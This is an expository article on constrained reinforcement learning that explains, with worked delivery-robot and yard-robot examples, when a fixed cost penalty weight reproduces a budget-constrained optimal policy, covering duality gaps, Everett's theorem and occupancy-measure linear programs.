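# When a fixed penalty weight can reproduce a cost-constrained optimal policy

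## The budget problem and the penalty problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward for finishing a task leaves out the harm that the agent may do along the way, so designers often record that harm separately, as a cost. They can then limit the cost with either a budget or a penalty. Under a budget, the agent earns as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays at or below a limit d. Under a penalty, the designer multiplies the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtracts the product from the reward, and the agent maximises the difference. A fixed weight can sometimes do the same job as a given budget, but not always. Whether it can depends mostly on the shape of the frontier, the curve of the highest reward attainable at each budget, and partly on what counts as doing the same job.

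### Decision processes and policies

Both problems start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. In *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Shwartz define it by five objects: a set of states, a set of actions, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and collects the reward, and the system moves at random to a new state. The probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

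A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The most general kind is a history-dependent policy, which can use everything that has happened so far and can choose actions at random. For example, a robot might slow down today because it nearly hit someone yesterday. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. It can still randomise, for instance by turning the robot left with probability 0.3 whenever it is at a certain junction. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always picks the same action in a given state.

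Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no general agreement on whether "stationary" excludes randomised policies. In their own chapter it does. Szepesvári's (2020) blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term to include them, which is more convenient for constrained problems. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy, so a designer loses nothing by ignoring randomised and history-dependent policies. This is no longer true when there is a cost limit, and a result about budgets and weights that holds for one class of policies can fail for another.

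To score a whole policy, one adds up its rewards over time, giving later steps less weight, and takes the average over everything random: the starting state, the moves of the system and the policy's own coin flips. The expected discounted reward is

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t counts the steps from zero and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, keeps the infinite sum finite. A second function c(s, a) records the cost of each action, and the same recipe gives the expected discounted cost,

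J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

J_C is an expectation, so a limit on it applies to the average cost over episodes, not to the cost of each one. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 20 in the tenth has an expected cost of 2.

An MDP with one or more such costs, each with its own budget, is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Szepesvári gives Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* as the basic reference. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the CMDP as the de facto standard for stating which policies a constrained agent may use. Some authors instead write each constraint as a second reward that must stay above a minimum, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

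### Two ways to hold the cost down

With one cost and a budget d, the budget problem is:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

The penalty problem, for a fixed weight λ ≥ 0, is:

maximise J_R(π) − λ J_C(π) over all policies π.

The second problem has no forbidden policies. It is also an ordinary MDP in disguise. Expectations and sums are linear, and reward and cost share the discount factor γ, so

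J_R(π) − λ J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The right-hand side is the expected discounted reward in an MDP with the same states, actions and transitions, and the single reward r − λc. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, make the same observation and conclude that picking a weight amounts to designing a reward. Much of the penalty's appeal is that any algorithm for ordinary MDPs will solve the penalty problem. A less welcome consequence is that, for any λ, at least one maximiser is deterministic. The budget problem has no such reduction. Szepesvári lists as a standard result that a CMDP can be recast as a linear program but not as an MDP with the same states and actions.

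Many papers write the penalised objective as J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), which includes the budget d. For a fixed λ, including d doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it adds the same constant, λd, to every policy's score.

The picture changes if λ may move. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, train an agent on the reward r − λc, but they raise λ after an episode that exceeds the budget and lower it after one that stays below. Behind such methods stands a problem with two nested optimisations,

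max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ],

which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as an unconstrained equivalent of the budget problem. The description is correct. If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimisation can push λ up without limit and the policy's score falls to minus infinity. If the policy keeps within the budget, λ = 0 is a best choice for the inner minimisation and the score is simply J_R(π). The outer maximisation therefore picks the best policy within budget. But λ here responds to each policy separately, whereas in the penalty problem one λ has to serve for all of them.

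Classical penalty methods are also closely related, but they penalize the agent only for the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, not for its whole cost. For this reason, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, exempt them from their criticism of fixed weights in deep learning.

### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot carrying one parcel across a busy campus illustrates both problems. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the slow route has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. One unit of cost can represent one near miss with a pedestrian. The designer sets a cost budget of 2. Always taking the fast route exceeds the budget, while always taking the slow route uses only half of it.

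As an MDP this has a single decision: one starting state, two actions, and then the episode ends. Discounting plays no part, and there is no history for a policy to use. There are two deterministic policies, "fast" and "slow". A randomised policy comes down to one number, the probability p of taking the fast route, with

J_R = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and J_C = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

The budget problem is to choose p between 0 and 1 so as to

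maximise 4 + 6p subject to 1 + 3p ≤ 2.

The penalty problem is to choose p between 0 and 1 so as to

maximise (4 + 6p) − λ(1 + 3p).

In the single-reward form of the penalty problem, the robot chooses between a fast route worth 10 − 4λ and a slow route worth 4 − λ. The designer can influence the outcome only by choosing λ before the robot sets out.

The two formulations require a designer to know different things beforehand. A budget is stated in units of harm, such as two near misses per delivery, which a safety officer can dispute and an inspector can check. A weight is an exchange rate between reward and near misses, and the designer learns the resulting cost only after the optimisation. Ray and colleagues object that there is no invertible map between the desired safety specification and the correct trade-off parameter that a designer could check before running the algorithm. OpenAI's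 *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same project, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a budget, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A weight can be too low or too high. In the simulated task Ant-Circle, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a weight of 1 produced policies with massive costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints for firm requirements, grant that a penalty may be the better model for a soft preference with no clear threshold.

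### Three senses in which the two can agree

A claim that a penalty weight matches a budget may be about numbers or about policies, and whether the designer can rely on it depends on which.

The claim about numbers uses the dual function g(λ), which is the maximum of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) over all policies for a given weight λ ≥ 0. Every g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within budget, because a policy that respects the budget has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, and subtracting λ times that amount cannot lower its score. The multiplier λ* is the weight that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best reward within budget. If the gap is zero, the two problems have equal optimal values once the constant λ*d is added back to the penalty score.

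Weak reproduction holds if, for some λ, an optimal policy for the budget problem also maximises the penalty problem. Other maximisers may exceed the budget or underuse it. Exact reproduction holds if, for some λ, every maximiser of the penalty problem is optimal for the budget problem. Only exact reproduction lets a designer give λ to a solver and accept whichever policy it returns, because the solver may return any maximiser of the penalty problem.

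Equal values imply weak reproduction, provided that a minimising weight λ* and an optimal budgeted policy π* both exist. With no gap, J_R(π*) equals g(λ*). Since π* keeps within the budget, its penalised score J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) is at least J_R(π*). The score also cannot exceed g(λ*), the maximum over all policies, so it equals g(λ*) and π* is a maximiser. This argument does not rule out other maximisers, so it does not establish exact reproduction. Weak reproduction, in turn, does not imply equal values. If the allowed policies are few, as when a designer forbids randomising, a weight can single out the best policy within budget even though that policy leaves part of the budget unspent and the duality gap stays open.

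In ordinary optimisation, too, an extra condition turns weak reproduction into exact reproduction. Ramirez and colleagues minimise a convex loss under convex constraints and show that, with the right coefficients, the constrained optimum is among the minimisers of the weighted sum, which is weak reproduction. If the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, the constrained optimum is the only minimiser and the reproduction is exact.

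Published claims of equivalence often rest on equal values, but readers can easily mistake them for claims of exact reproduction. Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero when rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies all the constraints. They then describe a "fundamental equivalence" between the constrained problem and its dual, and extend it to the problem with fixed weights. The theorem shows that two optimal values are equal. This implies weak reproduction, so the term "equivalence" has some basis, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy a solver returns will be optimal for the constrained problem. Girstl and colleagues cite the zero gap as the reason training with an adjustable weight will converge to the optimal policy given unlimited data. Because the zero gap only concerns values, that conclusion needs a further argument about how training settles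 among tied policies.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that solving the penalty problem at λ* is enough to solve the budget problem. He argues that the penalty problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy always solves it. If the belief were true, that policy would also solve the budget problem, but in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is suboptimal. In those CMDPs, the budgeted optimum is one of infinitely many policies that maximise the penalised objective.

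*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), which studies teams of agents that gather data from scattered targets, claims that the original problem and its version with a "Lagrangian penalty" share the same optimal solution. The setting is favourable because the constraints require every agent to reach its end point and no data to remain at the targets, so the penalised quantities must be zero and no policy can make them negative. Even then, the weight has to be large enough to make completing the task worthwhile. In the robot example, the budget of 2 lies between a route with cost 1 and a route with cost 4, so a weight can lead to a route that is either under or over budget.

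## How the reward–cost frontier decides which budgets a weight can reach

Every policy has an expected cost and an expected reward, so a designer can plot it as a point with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The points of all the allowed policies make up the achievable set. For the delivery robot, the slow route is the point (1, 4) and the fast route is the point (4, 10). The achievable set is the line segment between them if the robot may pick its route at random, and only the two points otherwise.

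The frontier F(d) is the highest expected reward attainable with expected cost at most d. It never falls as d grows, because a larger budget only adds policies to choose from. If the robot can choose between routes at random, its frontier starts at d = 1, follows F(d) = 2 + 2d up to d = 4, and stays at 10 for larger budgets. At the designer's budget of 2, the frontier is 6, which the robot earns by taking the fast route a third of the time. Without random choice, the frontier is a step function equal to 4 for 1 ≤ d < 4 and 10 for d ≥ 4.

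### Sliding a line over the achievable set

Policies with the same penalised score k all satisfy J_R = k + λJ_C. On the chart, this is a straight line of slope λ that meets the reward axis at height k. As the line slides upwards with its slope fixed, the last points it touches in the achievable set are the maximisers of the penalty problem. A point is supported if some line of slope zero or more touches it last in this way. For the robot, a line of slope 1 last touches the fast route, a line of slope 3 last touches the slow route, and a line of slope 2 lies along the whole segment between them.

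A fixed weight can reach a budget only if the frontier at that budget does not lie below a straight line joining two other achievable points. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where this condition fails everywhere between the frontier's ends. They minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With −cos x as the reward and sin x as the cost, the achievable set is a quarter circle from (0, −1) to (1, 0) that bends below the straight line between its ends. For a budget of 0.6, the best reward is −0.8. But any weight below 1 leads to a cost of 1, any weight above 1 leads to a cost of 0, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight leads to a cost near 0.6. Using the frontier's slope at that budget, 0.75, as the weight would still give a cost of 1, because the line with that slope through (0.6, −0.8) passes below the rest of the achievable set.

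### Everett's theorem

The policy that a weight returns is always the best one for the cost that it incurs. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, built a method for dividing up scarce resources on this fact. The proof takes three lines. Let π_λ be any maximiser of J_R − λJ_C, and let π be any policy that costs no more than π_λ. Then

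J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≤ J_R(π_λ) − λJ_C(π_λ), because π_λ is a maximiser;

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π_λ) − λ( J_C(π_λ) − J_C(π) ), after rearranging;

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π_λ), because neither λ nor the bracket is negative.

So π_λ is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. The proof assumes that the solver has found a true maximiser, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the achievable set. Everett stressed that the method works for arbitrary functions over any set. If a designer trains to a true maximiser at some weight and measures a cost of 1.7, no allowed policy with a cost of 1.7 or less earns more reward. However, the theorem gives a budget for a chosen weight, and the designer usually has a budget and needs to find the weight.

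Some help comes from the fact that a higher weight never leads to a higher cost. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ with maximisers π₁ and π₂. Under its own weight, each policy scores at least as well as the other:

J_R(π₁) − λ₁J_C(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) − λ₁J_C(π₂),

J_R(π₂) − λ₂J_C(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) − λ₂J_C(π₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)( J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₂) ) ≥ 0,

so π₂ costs no more than π₁. By the first inequality it earns no more either. This holds whichever of several tied maximisers the solver happens to return.

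A designer can therefore search for the weight by bisection, raising it when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is too low. Ramirez and colleagues replicate such a search for a neural network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero. The search took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. Bisection fails when the cost jumps past the target. The robot's cost is 4 at every weight below 2 and 1 at every weight above 2, so a search for a cost of 2 converges on the weight 2 but never produces that cost.

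### Testing a particular budget

If π* is optimal for the budget d, some weight weakly reproduces it if and only if π*'s point on the chart is supported, meaning that π* is a maximiser at some λ. If several policies tie for the best reward within budget, only one of their points needs to be supported for a weight to weakly reproduce an optimal policy. For exact reproduction, there must be some λ at which the line touches only points that are optimal for d.

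With finitely many policies, we can test whether the point of π* is supported by comparing π* with each of the others. A policy that costs more than π* scores no better as long as λ is at least its extra reward divided by its extra cost. A policy that costs less scores no better as long as λ is at most the reward it gives up divided by the cost it saves. Let λ_min be the largest of the lower limits (or zero, if that is larger) and λ_max the smallest of the upper limits. The point of π* is supported if and only if λ_min ≤ λ_max. Any weight strictly between them reproduces the budgeted optimum exactly, because every other point then scores less.

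Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, prove a condition of this form for compressing language models. From finitely many low-precision versions of a model's parameters, they choose the one that minimises output error, subject to a limit on how far the parameters drift from the originals. The version chosen under this limit also minimises the penalised error exactly when the penalty coefficient lies between a lower and an upper bound.

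The test is more useful for explaining why a weight works or fails than for choosing one. Ramirez and colleagues point out that to check the shape of the trade-off curve around the limit, a designer has to know the curve there, which means solving the constrained problem first.

The test applies to the optimal policy's point rather than to the budget, because the optimal policy may not use the whole budget. If the robot may not randomise, its best policy under a budget of 2 is the slow route, which has a cost of 1. The only alternative is the fast route, so λ_min = (10 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 2, and the weight has no upper limit. A weight of 3 therefore selects only the slow route, which reproduces the constrained optimum exactly even though no policy has a cost of 2.

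By itself, Everett's theorem guarantees that the slow route is optimal only for a budget of 1. The route is also optimal for a budget of 2 because no policy costing between 1 and 2 earns more than 4, but the designer cannot learn this from the solver's output. A third route could be the best within budget and still lie below the line joining the other two, in which case the solver would not return it at any weight.

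### The duality gap as a height

The dual function g(λ) also has a place on the chart. The touching line passes through the point of π_λ with slope λ, so at cost d its height is J_R(π_λ) + λ(d − J_C(π_λ)), which is g(λ). Every g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within budget, so

F(d) ≤ J_R(π_λ) + λ(d − J_C(π_λ)).

Solving the penalty problem at any one weight thus gives an upper bound on the reward of every policy within the budget. For the robot with a budget of 2, a weight of 3 returns the slow route and gives the bound 4 + 3(2 − 1) = 7. A weight of 1 returns the fast route and gives 10 + 1(2 − 4) = 8. A designer who has tried only the weight of 3 can keep the slow route, which earns 4, knowing that no policy within the budget beats it by more than 3. This again requires a true maximiser, because if training stops short of the maximum, the formula can give a number too low to be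 a bound.

A weight of 2 gives the lowest bound, 6, so the robot's multiplier λ* is 2. Repeating this minimisation at every budget gives a curve of lowest bounds, which is the concave envelope of the frontier. It lies on or above F because each of the lines does, and it is concave because the minimum of a family of straight lines is concave. It is also the lowest concave curve on or above F. Any other such curve has a straight line touching it from above at each budget inside its range. Sliding that line down until it touches the achievable set cannot raise it, so the lowest bound at that budget is no higher than the other curve.

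The duality gap is therefore the height of the concave envelope above F at d. If the robot is allowed to randomise, the envelope and F are both 6 at a budget of 2, so the gap is zero. If it is not allowed to randomise, F(2) is only 4 and the gap is 2, even though a weight of 3 reproduces the budgeted optimum. On the quarter circle, the envelope is the straight line between the ends. At a budget of 0.6, the envelope is −0.4 and F is −0.8, so the gap is 0.4.

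The lecture notes *Conditions for Strong Duality* prove the corresponding criterion for minimisation problems. Restated for reward maximisation, the criterion is that a multiplier closes the gap if and only if some non-vertical line meets the frontier at d and never goes below it.

A concave frontier has a supporting line of finite slope at every budget above the smallest feasible one, but may not have one at the smallest feasible budget itself. Suppose the best reward achievable within budget d is F(d) = √d, and the designer wants a cost of zero. With penalty weight λ, the penalty problem is to maximise √c − λc over the cost c. The solution, c = 1/(4λ²), shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weight meets the budget.

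Large gaps are less likely when many separate decisions share one budget. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (Bi and Tang, 2016) measures how far an activity is from convex by the greatest distance between its value curve and the curve's envelope. It reports an earlier bound showing that, under one shared linear limit, the gap is at most the largest of these distances, however many activities there are.

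Suppose 100 robots each choose between two routes, without randomising, and share a budget of 200 near misses. Sending 33 of them by the fast route gives the fleet 199 near misses and a reward of 598, compared with 600 on the envelope. The fleet's gap of 2 is the same as the gap for one robot, so the loss per robot falls from 2 to 0.02. The bound allows the fleet a gap of 6, because a single robot's staircase lies up to 6 below its envelope.

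### The weight as a price

If the frontier is concave and smooth at d, λ* is the slope of its tangent there. The multiplier is then the marginal reward of extra budget. The robot's multiplier of 2 means that raising the budget from 2 to 2.1 near misses per delivery would earn 0.2 more reward. Economists call this a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it has the same meaning in constrained reinforcement learning. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, from the same lecture notes as the criterion above, proves that the multiplier equals the derivative of the optimal value with respect to the limit. The proof assumes that the objective, the constraint, the solution and the multiplier all vary smoothly.

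At a corner of the frontier, a range of weights gives the same policy. At a budget of 4, the robot's frontier has slope 2 on the left and slope 0 on the right, so any weight from 0 up to but not including 2 returns the fast route. A designer can misjudge the weight within that range and still get the right policy. Budgets between 1 and 4 leave no such margin, because the frontier is straight there and they all correspond to the same weight, 2.

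A fixed weight λ penalizes every unit of cost equally, so the best policy keeps incurring cost as long as doing so adds more than λ in reward per unit. If returns diminish, it stops when the next unit would add less than λ. On the quarter circle, returns increase, so if any amount of cost is worth incurring, the maximum amount is best.

Following work that goes back to Everett, Sirri (2024), in *Closing the Duality Gap on Integer Linear Programming*, replaces the fixed penalty per unit of cost with a more general penalty function. This function must never decrease, must lie on or above the frontier everywhere, and must meet it at the budget. One of Sirri's examples has four yes-or-no choices with rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, costs of 8, 4, 6 and 10, and a budget of 11. The best selection takes the two middle items, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 10. No straight line gives a bound below 10.8,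 although a weight of 0.9 does pick those two items. Sirri's "hatch function", a rising line with a flat stretch that lies on the frontier's step at the budget, lowers the bound to 10. In sequential decision problems, however, a nonlinear function of a policy's expected cost is not an expected sum of charges for single actions, so the penalised problem would no longer be an ordinary MDP with a modified reward.

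### The gaps in Everett's method

Everett called his method "fail-safe" only in the sense that any solution it finds is a true one. He did not guarantee a multiplier for every budget, but reported that the method succeeds in a surprising fraction of cases. He called the costs that no multiplier produces "gaps". These gaps are ranges of cost, whereas the duality gap is a difference in reward. For the robot that may not randomise, the gap contains every cost between 1 and 4.

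Charnes and Cooper (1965) disputed the description in *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*. They showed that the method can break down in simple problems where only the objective is non-convex. Each multiplier problem in these cases is easy to solve, but they saw no way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the desired one. Everett (1965) replied in the same issue of *Operations Research* with *Comments on Preceding Note*.

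Their objection concerns whether the method finds anything useful for a given budget, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The quarter circle supports their objection. If the decision variable is the cost itself, the constraint is linear and only the objective has the wrong curvature. The multiplier solutions are costs of 0 and 1. Averaging these two decisions to meet a budget of 0.6 gives a reward of −0.8, the best any single decision can achieve but well below the envelope's −0.4. Choosing between the two at random, with a probability of 0.6 for the costlier one, earns −0.4 on average.

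Everett had left open how to choose the next multiplier when there are several constraints. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, filled this in. They accepted that for many practical problems no suitable multipliers exist, and looked for ones whose solutions come close enough to the budget to be useful. Suppose that earlier trials have produced policies with costs C₁, …, Cₙ and rewards R₁, …, Rₙ. Their linear program assigns each policy a share wᵢ ≥ 0 so as to

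maximise Σ wᵢRᵢ subject to Σ wᵢCᵢ ≤ d and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Solving the program also gives a dual value for each constraint. The dual value of the budget constraint becomes the next λ. The dual value of the constraint that the shares add up to 1, u₀, is the highest penalised score at this λ among the policies tried so far. If the penalty problem at this λ has a maximum above u₀, the search adds its solution to the list and solves the program again. Otherwise, the search stops.

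With one budget, the program usually draws a line between two known points on either side of d and uses its slope as the next weight. If trial weights of 0 and 5 have already returned the robot's fast and slow routes, the program assigns a share of one third to the fast route and two thirds to the slow one. The new weight is 2 and u₀ is 2. Both routes score 2 at that weight, so the search ends with an average reward of 6.

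When the set of alternatives is finite, Brooks and Geoffrion show that this procedure is the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and that it stops after finitely many steps. Its solution lies on the concave envelope and needs at most one more policy than there are budgets. If the achievable points lie close together near the envelope, some of the policies with positive shares will be good approximate answers on their own. Brooks and Geoffrion add that the shares can also be probabilities, and that where random choice is acceptable, the designer should have posed the problem that way. Random choice makes the frontier concave by filling in the parts that lie below the envelope.

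They also relaxed Everett's requirement that the solution use up the budget exactly. The cost must still equal the limit when the multiplier is positive, but it may fall below the limit when the multiplier is zero. Policies that meet these conditions are optimal, but some optimal policies, such as the robot's slow route at a weight of 3, do not. The conditions are equivalent to a zero duality gap with a multiplier and a policy that attain it.

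Integer programming has a similar test. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a paper on allocating capital among yes-or-no projects, finds that multipliers can produce an optimal solution if and only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of the convex set that the linear constraints define.

### Several objectives at once

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state a more general form of the same theorem, for engineering designs with several objectives, in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, which covers the computer-aided design of load-bearing structures. A design is efficient if no other design is at least as good on every objective and better on one, and the efficient designs together form the Pareto front. Optimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an efficient design, much as Everett's theorem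 suggests. The converse, that weighted sums recover the whole front, holds if the achievable set becomes convex once all dominated points are added to it.

For one reward and one cost, the dominated points are those below or to the right of an achievable point. Adding them fills in everything under the frontier, so the condition is equivalent to F being concave. The achievable set can be non-convex away from the frontier without affecting this. However, the theorem allows a weight of zero on the reward, which corresponds to a vertical line that no finite λ can produce.

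Budgets can recover every efficient design, whatever the front's shape, because one can set each budget to the design's own cost. In practice, however, a budget that is too tight leaves no feasible design. In numerical experiments, De Weer and colleagues found that fronts consist of pieces from several local fronts and can be broken as well as non-convex. Depending on the front's shape, both weighted sums and budgets left clusters of designs in some places and holes in others. With weighted sums, designs cluster at sharp corners, where many weights give nearly the same design, and holes appear wherever the front is non-convex.

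## Why randomised policies guarantee that a suitable weight exists

No fixed weight can reproduce the optimal policy for a budget where the frontier dips below the straight line between two achievable points. In a CMDP, the frontier cannot dip this way if the agent may choose its actions at random, because some policy then achieves each point on the line. This is easy to see for the delivery robot, which makes one decision, but harder for an agent that makes thousands in a row, because its expected reward is a complicated function of its action probabilities. The standard proof instead describes a policy by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

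### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time that π spends on each pair of state and action:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability when the agent follows π. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Every visit to a pair brings the same reward, so these shares determine the policy's expected reward and cost:

(1 − γ) J_R(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a),

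(1 − γ) J_C(π) = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a).

Both right-hand sides are linear in ν, so averaging two occupancy measures averages their rewards and costs. The same ν appears in both sums because reward and cost share the discount factor.

Neither quantity is so simple in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot starts work in a busy yard. At each step it either moves a crate, which earns 1 and causes 0.4 near misses on average, or drives to its dock and stays there, which earns and costs nothing. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never docks has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a robot that docks at once has 0 for both. If the robot moves a crate with probability q at each step until it docks, its reward is

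J_R = q / (1 − 0.9q).

At q = 0.5 this is 0.91, but the average of the rewards at q = 0 and q = 1 is 5, so J_R is not concave in q. The robot earns a reward at the tenth step only if it has chosen to keep working ten times in a row, so halving q cuts the reward by much more than half.

The set of policies within budget can also fail to be convex. Suppose that harm occurs only if an agent takes a risky action at each of two successive steps, which it does with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability of harm is then p₁p₂. If the limit is 0.2, an agent that takes only the first risk complies, and so does one that takes only the second, but an agent halfway between them, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, exceeds the limit at 0.25. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small CMDP in which the reward is not concave and the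 allowed set is not convex. Ordinary theorems about concave maximisation therefore do not apply directly to policies.

### The budget problem as a linear program

Not every list of shares is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so the shares have to satisfy one flow equation for each state s:

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

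where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′) from which the agent might arrive. Conversely, any non-negative shares that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. The budget problem is therefore to choose the numbers ν(s, a) so as to

maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d, the flow equations, and ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, credits the linear-programming approach for finite problems to Manne. He notes that one advantage of this approach is that it can handle limits on secondary costs. Such limits make dynamic programming, the usual method of working out the best action state by state, infeasible or awkward. A budget adds one more inequality to the linear program.

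For the yard robot with a budget of 2, let x be the share of time spent moving crates and y the share spent driving to the dock. The flow equation for the yard is x + y = 0.1 + 0.9x, and the budget requires 0.4x ≤ 0.2. The best choice is x = 0.5, which makes y = 0.05 and leaves 0.45 for the dock. Dividing x by 1 − γ gives a reward of 5.

### From shares of time back to a policy

The solution of the program is a list of shares, and the robot needs a rule for acting. The rule is to take each action in proportion to its share of the time spent in that state:

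π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s), where ν(s) = Σₐ ν(s, a).

In states with ν(s) = 0, any choice works because the agent never visits them. The yard robot should move a crate with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11.

Szepesvári proves in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that this stationary policy has exactly the occupancy measure it came from. Replacing ν(s′, a′) by ν(s′)π′(a′ | s′) in the flow equations turns them into

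ν(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′) P′(s | s′),

where P′(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π′. The shares of time that π′ itself spends in each state satisfy the same equations, and because γ is below 1 the equations have only one solution. The two sets of state shares therefore agree. Multiplying both by π′(a | s) shows that the shares for pairs agree as well.

The proof also holds when the original shares come from a policy that uses the whole history, or from a coin mixture, in which the agent draws one of several policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. The occupancy measure of a coin mixture is the average of its policies' measures, weighted by their probabilities of being drawn. Some stationary policy has that same measure, so stationary policies can achieve every combination of reward and cost that coin mixtures can.

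Randomising once at the start and randomising at every step need different probabilities to give the same expected reward and cost. If the yard robot tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to work for ever or dock at once, its expected reward is 5 and its expected cost is 2. The stationary policy that matches these values keeps working with probability 10/11 at each step.

The two ways of randomising also produce different episodes. Under the coin mixture, half of the episodes have no cost. Under the stationary policy, the robot docks at once in only one episode out of eleven, and it may also move three crates and then dock, which never happens under the coin mixture. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, note that in general a stationary policy may match a mixture's occupancy measure without matching its distribution over trajectories.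 The two have the same expected cost, so a budget on expected cost allows both or neither, but a limit on the cost of single episodes could allow one and exclude the other.

### Why the frontier is concave

Take any two budgets d₁ and d₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂, and a number α between 0 and 1. A coin mixture that picks π₁ with probability α has a cost of

α J_C(π₁) + (1 − α) J_C(π₂) ≤ αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂

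and a reward of αF(d₁) + (1 − α)F(d₂). A stationary policy matches both numbers, and it is one of the policies allowed under the budget αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂. The best reward under that budget is at least as high, so

F(αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂) ≥ αF(d₁) + (1 − α)F(d₂),

which is the definition of a concave function. If no best policy exists for one of the budgets, policies that come arbitrarily close to the best reward serve equally well. Mixing any two policies in the same way shows that the achievable set is convex.

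The yard robot's frontier, F(d) = 2.5d for budgets up to 4, is a straight line. Its reward is a sharply curved function of q, but its cost curves in exactly the same way, so reward rises in proportion to cost.

### Finite problems: a weight for every feasible budget

If there are finitely many states and actions, the flow equations describe a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Denardo and colleagues recall that its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Reward and cost are linear in ν, so the achievable set is a polygon, the projection of this polytope onto a plane. Each corner of the polygon is achieved by at least one deterministic policy.

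A best policy within budget lies either at a corner or on an edge between two corners, so a coin mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough for one budget. Denardo and colleagues sharpen this result by showing that, with K budgets, some optimal policy is a coin mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. For one budget, the designer therefore needs only two policies that differ in one state, as the yard robot's two policies differ in the yard.

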